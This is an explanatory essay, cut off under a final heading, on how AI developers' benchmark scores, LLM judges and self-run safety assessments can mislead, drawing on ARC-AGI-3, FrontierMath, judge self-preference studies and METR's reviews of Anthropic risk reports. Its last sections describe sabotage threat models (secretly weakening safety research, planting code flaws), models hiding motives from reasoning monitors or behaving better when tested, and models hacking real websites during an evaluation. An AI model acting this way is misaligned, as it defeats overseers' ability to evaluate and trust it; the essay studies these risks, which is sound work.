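A developer's choice of comparison model affects what readers can learn from a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for an earlier model, reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7%, at about 75 minutes, for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison helps existing customers decide whether to upgrade, but not whether to choose OpenAI or Anthropic.

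Extra attempts can greatly raise a score. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on one try will solve 87.5% of them at least once in three tries. The developer can accurately report that figure if it discloses the three tries, but a rival that scores 60% on a single try is the better model. A developer can also ask the model the same question several times and submit the most common answer. On questions that a model answers correctly 60% of the time, the most common of five independent answers will be right at least 68% of the time.

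The test setup can matter more than any of these other choices, and OpenAI's scores on one reasoning test, discussed below, are an example. It is also the easiest choice to defend, since someone has to decide what software surrounds a model and no option is perfectly neutral.

### The best of several equal variants

A developer may test several variants of a model and publish the score of only one. Suppose n variants all have the same true score μ, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score will on average be

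μ + σ·m_n, where m_n = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz.

In this formula, φ(z) is the bell curve's height at z, and Φ(z)^(n−1) is the probability that the other n − 1 variants all score below z. The formula multiplies by n because any of the n variants could score highest. The table assumes a true score of 70% and noise of 2 points.

| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard deviations (m_n) | Expected published score |
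|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 73.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.0% |

By testing ten variants and reporting the best score, the developer gains about 3 points without improving anything. If a competitor has a model whose true score is 72% and tests it once, the developer's worse model will appear a point ahead on average. Nobody has falsified a result, and the developer may sincerely believe that it picked its best variant.

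In practice, variants of a model usually differ in quality, and choosing the best one is then ordinary product development. The customer gets a better model, but its published score still tends to be too high. Developers can correct this by choosing the variant on one test and publishing its score on a fresh one, because luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the second.

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of preferred developers test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the scale such leaderboards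 generally use, a model that leads another by 100 points would win about 64% of the votes between them instead of 50%.

That simulated gain seems too large to be noise alone. By the formula above, picking the best of ten equally good variants would gain 100 points only if the noise were about 65 points. With 3,000 votes per model against equally strong, well-measured opponents, the noise would be only about 6 points and the gain about 10. The rest would have to come from real differences between the variants or from much smaller samples of votes.

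But even 10 points can change a model's rank when the leaders are close together. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes experiments on the live site in which submitting several variants gave an advantage even when the underlying models were identical or nearly identical. The site's operators denied that this was unfair, saying every developer was welcome to submit more models. That reply would be stronger if every developer had known about private testing and been able to do as much of it. It also doesn't address the effect on readers, who can't adjust for selection unless they know how many variants a developer tried.

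### An outside check of developers' scores

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, checked whether developers' published scores were accurate. It tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
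| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. It looked for signs that developers had boosted their scores by submitting the most common of several answers, and found none.

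Epoch's comparison of its own GPQA scores with those published for each model is good evidence against large exaggerations on this test. Small ones are harder to rule out, because a gap had to reach roughly 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to count as significant. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so the comparison uses a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. That difference could easily be luck, but it is also about what a developer would gain by running a test with 2 points of noise twice and publishing the better result.

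Developers would find it hard to exaggerate their GPQA scores. The questions are fixed and outsiders can run them cheaply, so an inflated score would soon embarrass the company that published it. We should expect less accuracy where outsiders can't repeat the test, such as on a developer's internal benchmarks or on long tasks that cost thousands of dollars to run. Epoch's check also doesn't cover the choice of tests, so a developer could publish only accurate scores and still leave out those on which its model did badly.

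### Who paid for the test and who saw the answers

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to many of the problems and solutions. The research group that runs FrontierMath made OpenAI's role public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. The group later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. The group also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on the material.

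Even if OpenAI kept that promise, access could have helped. A company with access to the problems can test ten variants of a model on them and release the one that scores best, or notice which kinds of problem its models fail and find similar ones for training. A rival without access can't do either. The best protection is a set of problems the developer has never seen. If its model does much worse on those than on the rest, even though they are no harder, access has probably inflated its score.

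In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. By then, its models had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which was better evidence of their ability because there were no existing answers to leak. OpenAI's early access to FrontierMath therefore can't be the main reason its models are good at mathematics, although it could still affect a close comparison with a rival.

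Some evaluators have financial ties to the companies they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* notes that Scale AI, which supplies training data, ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. Such an evaluator has a reason to favour tests that suit its clients. It may also do so by accident if the people who write a client's training data also judge the answers. The paper proposes that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to developers.

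### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests a model on simple games it has never seen. The model gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 benchmark setup, which the company said in July 2026 was partly to blame for the result. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The software also deleted the oldest parts of the game record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material instead of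 deleting it. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI said in its defence that it trains its models to work this way and uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without any company's special settings, so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder. Both positions are reasonable. Customers who build products on OpenAI's service can normally use those settings, so the adapted score is a better guide to the performance they will get. Someone who wants to compare models under the same conditions needs the standard score.

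Identical conditions can still be unfair, because a setup that deletes private reasoning does more harm to a model that relies on it heavily. The argument was also partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some newer features.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups and labels them separately. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for the other two models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

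| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on one setup but almost 30 points lower on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup, according to Faisal, which puts it 11 points ahead of Astra there. A chart comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% would use correct figures but show OpenAI's model 19 points ahead, because the scores come from different setups.

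Mixing the setups also exaggerates progress over time. The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is 92 points, but on the standard setup the gain is 55 points, which is still a very large improvement in a short time.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph, which doesn't name the setup. Nobody hid the lower score, since ARC Prize published both on the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes. But a customer who read only the opening paragraph could easily have compared the 99.9% with another company's standard score. Adding "with OpenAI's own settings" would have prevented that.

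GPT-6 Astra's two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. ARC Prize tested six levels on each setup. On the adapted setup, the scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, so publishing the best one made little difference. But on the standard setup they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a developer could make the model look much better or worse by choosing the level.

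### Legitimate tuning and misleading comparison

Adjusting a test setup to suit a model is legitimate if customers can use the same setup and the improvement carries over to tasks the developer hasn't seen. OpenAI's two settings do well by that standard because they are general features and work on games that ARC Prize keeps private. GPT-6 Astra's best adapted run also cost less than its best standard run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

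The company blog Noqta reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, would allow general settings open to every customer but not a setup custom-made for the test. ARC Prize's own experiments illustrate the problem with custom setups. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another when using a setup that engineers had built around specific public games.

A fair comparison also requires similar effort on both sides. If a developer spends a month finding the best instructions for its own model and gives a rival's model the default ones, part of its lead will come from that work. Copilot CLI may have had this kind of advantage at Microsoft. To avoid this, evaluators can let each developer prepare its own model within the same budget, or use default settings for both and say so.

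### What readers need to know

Details of the method are more useful to readers than a declared conflict of interest. If a developer says that it published the best of ten similar variants and that their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a reader can subtract about 3 points to correct for that selection. A disclosure that the authors work for Microsoft doesn't give readers enough information to do this.

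A developer should state how many variants and runs it tried and how it chose between them. It should give the setup, number of attempts and cost for every model in the comparison, including its rivals'. Readers also need to know who paid for the test, who had seen the questions beforehand, and which tests the developer ran but left out. The omitted tests are the hardest to check because only the developer knows about them. It could make its account of them more credible by publishing its list of tests before the model is ready.

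ARC Prize, an outside evaluator, already does much of this. It publishes its testing code and replays of the games, and names its donors, which include AI companies. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. For a model that is already public, results must appear within 30 days of the test, even if a sponsor dislikes them.

ARC Prize's figures need careful reading. It reports a single run at each setting instead of an average, so some differences may be noise. On the standard setup, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no extra reasoning and 17.5% with a little, a gap that is hard to interpret without a second run. The testing policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet every GPT-6 Astra run in the published results cost at least $17,000. Outsiders can spot this inconsistency because ARC Prize published both the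 rule and the costs.

A large company choosing between coding tools can avoid many of these problems by running its own randomised trial, because the sellers then don't choose the tasks or decide which results count. Smaller customers may have too little work or too few engineers for a trial to detect a difference of a few points, so they have to rely more on scores published by others.

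## When a developer's own model does the judging

A computer can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but there is no key for whether a summary is clear or a research plan is promising. Human experts can judge these things, but they are slow and expensive, so developers and academic researchers often have an AI model do the grading. Sometimes the grader is the same model that wrote the answer, or a closely related one.

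### How a model grades an answer

Whoever runs the evaluation writes a prompt containing the original task, the answer to be graded and a rubric (a list of criteria). For a summary of a news article, the rubric might award up to four points for accuracy, three for covering the main events and three for clarity. The grading model, usually called the judge, returns a score, often with a short explanation. A program extracts the score, repeats the process for several hundred articles and averages the results.

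In the other common format, the judge receives two answers to the same task and picks the better one. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so careful evaluators run each comparison in both orders. The result is a win rate, such as one system's answer being preferred for 58% of articles.

The rubric can favour one model even if the judge has no bias. A rubric that rewards thoroughness, for example, will tend to favour a model that writes long answers.

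### Separating merit from self-preference

Judge self-preference is the tendency of a model used as a grader to score its own or related models' outputs higher than their quality warrants. To measure it, researchers need a reference standard, such as the average score from a group of experts. If J is the judge's average score and R is the reference score, self-preference is

(J_own − R_own) − (J_other − R_other).

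Suppose model A grades its own summaries and model B's out of 10, and experts grade the same summaries.

| | A's summaries | B's summaries | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Score from experts | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| Excess over the experts' score | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The experts also score A's summaries higher than B's, but by 0.6 points instead of a full point. The other 0.4 is self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the judge's score for its own answers minus the reference score, which would be 0.8 here. Half of that is general leniency, since model A also scores B's summaries 0.4 points higher than the experts do.

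The calculation is only as accurate as the expert judgments it uses as a reference. If the experts dislike A's style for reasons unrelated to quality, some of A's real merit will look like bias.

### Whether the effect survives better controls

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024), an early study, examined whether models favour their own text because they can recognise it. The researchers had models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, grade summaries and pick out their own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries about 74% of the time without special training. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it rose roughly in proportion.

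Panickssery and colleagues used "self" to mean only that the same underlying model wrote and graded the text. They didn't claim that a model has any notion of itself, and they pointed out that a model can favour its own text without being able to identify it. The models they tested are now long out of date.

Later researchers doubted that authorship explained all of the measured favouritism. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, then has to choose between that answer and another model's correct one, Canberra. It may pick Sydney because it gets the question wrong, and might have picked it whoever wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by comparing such verdicts with similar cases in which self-preference was impossible.

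Only 51% of the examples from earlier research remained statistically significant under this control. But those examples accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the original results, so the ones that lost significance had mostly shown weak self-preference.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges scored selections that they and other models had made, without labels showing which model had made each one. After adjusting for quality, the researchers found no significant self-preference on any of the criteria. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections the biggest advantage over others', but nearly every judge ranked those selections among the best. Two other judges gave inflated scores and barely distinguished good work from bad. Labels identifying the model that made a selection did bias the scores, in both directions.

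Even in the blind test, the estimated effect varied substantially between judges. A developer usually relies on one or two judges, so an average near zero across ten doesn't show that its own are neutral. To find out, the developer has to measure self-preference for the judges and tasks it uses.

### Judges related to the models they grade

Having an older model grade a newer one helps less than it seems to, because developers often train new models partly on text written by earlier ones. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested judges on "student" models that had learned from the judges' own output, and found that each judge favoured its students, a bias known as preference leakage. The bias was stronger for smaller students and certain types of question, and particularly hard to detect on subjective questions.

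Leakage can also help a competitor. If another company trained its model on Claude's output, a Claude judge might overrate that model too.

### Why several judges can make the same mistake

Using judges from several developers reduces self-preference, but the judges may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they gave the same wrong answer. Their wrong answers matched substantially more often when the models came from the same developer or shared the same basic design. They also matched more often when both models were accurate, so choosing the most accurate judges may make their remaining errors more alike.

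A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent judges.

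Agreement between judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In the nine-judge study, all nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. When the judges were all right or all wrong, they were wrong 15% of the time. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

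Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general-purpose language models with a specialised grading model called Jev. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when they used more reasoning effort. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human graders sometimes disagreed with one another or followed unwritten conventions. The data could not separate those explanations from a shared flaw in the judges.

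### Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) describes the underlying concern as a shift from AI collaborating with people to AI making the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research.

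Deciding who led a project is different from grading its quality, but a model could make a similar mistake by giving Claude too much credit. Suppose the rater sorts each piece of work into Claude-led or human-led. It recognises 90% of the Claude-led work, but also labels 10% of the human-led work as Claude's. If Claude really led 20% of the work, the rater would report

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%.

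The rater could also underestimate the share of work led by Claude. If it correctly labelled all human-led work but only 80% of Claude-led work, it would produce a figure of 26% when the true share was 32.5%.

The February figure is some evidence against a large error in Claude's favour. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of human-led work, the February figure would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. If Anthropic used the same method in both months, the rater's error rate on human-led work must have been below about 1% in February. That error rate may have risen since, because as people and Claude share more of the decisions, it becomes harder to tell who led a project. Still, most of the increase is probably real, even if the true share is well above or below 26%.

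Anthropic said it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor metrics such as this one, and to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could test the ratings by judging a random sample of projects without seeing the model's assessments.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is consistent with Claude taking a larger role, but it doesn't show how much of the work Claude led, because the pace of progress could double whether that share was 15% or 40%.

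### How well models judge safety research

Developers may eventually want models to decide which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), produced for Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested how well models can do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a set of research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

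The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. A pair was included only if the researchers who set the preferred answer were strongly confident in it and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. One model wrote all the proposals, so a judge couldn't affect its score by favouring its own work over another model's.

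With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each one stuck to it.

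Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers, but they caution that the test has too few pairs to rank the current models reliably.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 had used very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores. The result is therefore better evidence about quick judgements than about what a model could do with a day to investigate.

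METR also found weaknesses in models' judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), its staff thought none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These gaps may not last, because METR found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

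Both sets of tests are more relevant to safety evaluations and risk reports that rely on a model to judge research quality or danger than to Anthropic's 26% estimate. They don't directly measure that estimate's accuracy, since identifying who made a decision is probably easier than judging whether it was a good one.

### How bias and commercial motive can compound

Self-preference is a statistical property of the judge model. A university researcher with no stake in Anthropic would get the same skewed scores from a Claude judge as Anthropic's staff would. A commercial motive instead affects which judge and rubric people choose and which results they publish.

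A judge's bias toward its developer's model can add to the bias from choosing a favourable rubric. Suppose two models are equally good, but one developer's judge picks that developer's model 54% of the time. The developer tries three equally reasonable rubrics, each of which shifts the result randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, and publishes the most favourable result. This adds about 1.7 points on average, so the published win rate averages about 55.7%. Having neutral staff choose the rubric would remove the 1.7 points but not the 4 points from the judge's bias.

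Motivated reasoning also makes the developer's staff less likely to check a judge that favours their own model than one that favours a rival. If the developer then trains its next model to score well with the same judge, that model may learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, so its scores can rise faster than its quality.

It isn't always clear which result would suit a developer. A high estimate of Claude's role in research advertises Claude, but Anthropic published its 26% figure days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. The figure also supported the case for a slowdown, which could reduce the company's sales.

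### Checking and correcting the judge

The easiest precaution is to hide which model wrote each answer, since labels can bias a judge that is otherwise fair. But a model may still recognise its own style, as GPT-4 often did. An evaluator could first have another model rewrite every answer in the same style, but this risks adding mistakes or removing real differences in clarity.

Using another developer's model as the judge helps if none of that developer's models are being compared. If an OpenAI model compares Claude with another OpenAI model, it may favor the OpenAI model. Averaging scores from both companies' models cancels self-preference only if it is equally strong in both. A panel of models from several uninvolved developers is better, though the evaluator should allow for shared errors when deciding how much weight to give the panel's agreement.

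Checking the judge against human grades can catch both self-preference and shared errors. People grade a random sample of each model's outputs without seeing the judge's scores. The evaluator then calculates how much the judge overrates each model on average and subtracts that amount from the judge's scores for that model's other outputs. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small trusted sample to choose the panel's voting method before applying it to new data.

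The sample has to be large enough to detect self-preference, which was 0.4 points for model A in the earlier example. If the gap between the judge's score and the experts' score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across summaries, a sample of 50 summaries from each model would give a margin of error of about 0.6 points, which is too large. With 200 from each, the margin would be about 0.3 points, which is just small enough.

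Human grades are a poor standard when people disagree. Before discussion, the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed on which proposal was better only about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among researchers who were strongly confident after discussion, and requiring a large gap in scores raised it further. But each filter removes close calls, so a judge that does well on the remaining comparisons may still do badly on close ones.

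Human graders may also share the developer's interest in a good result if they work for the developer and know which answers came from its model. Outside graders who don't know which model wrote each answer would be a better check, especially if someone other than the developer draws the sample.

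## How developers assess the safety of their own models

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework each describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would then do. Each company writes and publishes its own policy, tests its models against it and decides whether they have reached its thresholds. If a mistaken safety judgement contributed to a catastrophe, the company would pay for only part of the damage.

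### From threshold to release

The developer first has to set a threshold, the level of ability at which it will take extra precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

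"Sustained", "expect" and "plausible" all leave room for judgement. Suppose a company's models now gain 19 points a year on an ability index. If the company uses its best earlier year as the baseline, when the gain was 10 points, progress is 1.9 times as fast. If it counts only an 18-month stretch as sustained, and the best earlier one averaged 9 points a year, progress is 2.1 times as fast and the company has crossed its threshold.

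A developer can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In the 2026 versions, it changed its thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds the new wording on research acceptable but worries that the weapons threshold now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He expects that a leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless will change the threshold or find another way around it. Some revisions are sensible, because nobody could write precise thresholds in 2023 for the models of 2026. But a developer needs better reasons for a change when one of its models is already close to the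 threshold.

Next, the developer designs and runs the tests. It can raise a model's benchmark score by giving the model many attempts and the best possible software. But it gains by making less effort when it wants to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because a weak test setup can make the model look safe.

Tests can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a large retrospective review, which it began after a similar problem at OpenAI.

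Assessors then have to interpret the results. An assessor could honestly call Anthropic's Model 2, which the company uses only internally, either a large advance or a small one. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. But on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress.

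The developer sets out its conclusions in a risk report, a written argument about how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards suffice. The developer also chooses the evidence, the wording and the passages to remove before publication. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), Claude reviews the misalignment assessment, which is a weak check because Claude is Anthropic's own model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

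Finally, the developer decides whether to sell the model, use it only internally or do neither. Internal use attracts much less public attention than a launch. It prevents customers from misusing the model, but the model can still misbehave inside the company or speed up the development of a more dangerous one.

### A harmful release with an accurate estimate

Better assessment doesn't always lead to better decisions. Suppose a company correctly estimates that a release would earn it 100 and has a 2% chance of causing harm worth 10,000. The expected harm is 200, so society expects to lose 100 overall, if we ignore any benefit to customers beyond what they pay. If the company would bear only 30% of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, its expected cost is 60. It therefore expects to gain 40, and goes ahead with a release that is bad for everyone else.

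Now suppose a second company's interests match society's because it would bear all the harm, but motivated reasoning leads its safety team to put the chance of harm too low, at 0.5%. The company expects harm of 50 and a net gain of 50, so it also releases the model.

In general, a company that earns B, bears a share s of harm H and estimates the probability of harm at k times its true value p will release the model when

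B > s · k · p · H.

Society is better off with a release only when p is below B/H, which is 1% in this example.

| Company | Share of harm it bears (s) | Estimate relative to the truth (k) | Releases if the true chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears all the harm and estimates accurately | 100% | 1 | 1% |
| Bears part of the harm and estimates accurately | 30% | 1 | 3.3% |
| Bears all the harm and underestimates it | 100% | 0.25 | 4% |
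| Bears part of the harm and underestimates it | 30% | 0.25 | 13.3% |

The effects of the two problems multiply. If an independent assessor corrected the last company's estimate, the company would stop releasing models with a 10% chance of causing the harm, but would still release those with a 3% chance.

For the worst harms, the company's share of the harm may be far below 30%, because it can't lose more than it owns. If the company were worth 1,000, it would bear at most 10% of a harm of 10,000. But releases can also benefit customers greatly. If customers gained 150 beyond what they paid, the release in the first example would be worth 50 to society, and blocking it would be a mistake.

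Requiring a developer to act on its own safety assessment can make the assessment worse. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if a model crossed a threshold and the required safeguards weren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the commitment created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026.

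Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy change broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. The change probably made it easier for Anthropic's staff to admit that a model was dangerous, because the admission would have fewer consequences. But it also left the company freer to go ahead with the model anyway.

### Two reports on sabotage

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments several times since 2025. The first review covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this might happen with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, such as a model secretly weakening safety research or planting flaws in code. It argued that the risk was very low because the models were unreliable at long tasks, couldn't reliably hide what they were doing and were unlikely to have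 stable, dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with all of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic relied partly on reading the text in which a model works through a problem, and METR thought a model might act on bad motives without mentioning them there. METR also thought Opus 4 might complete hour-long software tasks reliably if someone spent enough on the test setup, for example by running it 1,000 times and taking the most common answer. This mattered little to the conclusion, because such a setup would be expensive and impractical for sabotage.

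The review also improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR compared the public text with the unredacted original and judged the deletions reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about how it had ruled out a dramatic difference in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model.

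The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak. Its main concern was that the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it and behave better than usual. METR also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested there might be more.

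METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence about the model, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when deciding on the release. A model that stays inside the company, such as Model 2, will never have evidence from public use. An outside evaluator can therefore agree with a developer's conclusion even if the developer didn't have good enough grounds for it at the time.

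### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

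METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey and the surrounding argument did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. The lowest available answer to the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who each put it at 1%, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

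Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

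Following up was reasonable, since people do misread surveys, but Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied more risk. The follow-up could therefore correct misreadings that overstated the risk, but not those that understated it. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, and rated this a minor issue. Even without pressure, such one-sided checking could bias the results towards reassurance.

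The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level. A heading above the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, because of its earlier experiments on programmers.

The argument had a more basic gap. Anthropic had treated the absence of full automation as enough reason to call the risk low, but a model that can't fully automate research might still carry out every experiment while people choose the direction, and that could speed up progress enormously.

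METR published two versions of this review. The first assessed the report as METR had received it, and the second anticipated corrections Anthropic planned to make. In the second, METR dropped its complaint about the miscounted answer and a minor one about the word "modest", but still judged the evidence inadequate. In both versions METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research.

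METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested tracking measures that would give earlier warning, such as how quickly Anthropic's training methods were becoming more efficient.

### The August report and the factor of two

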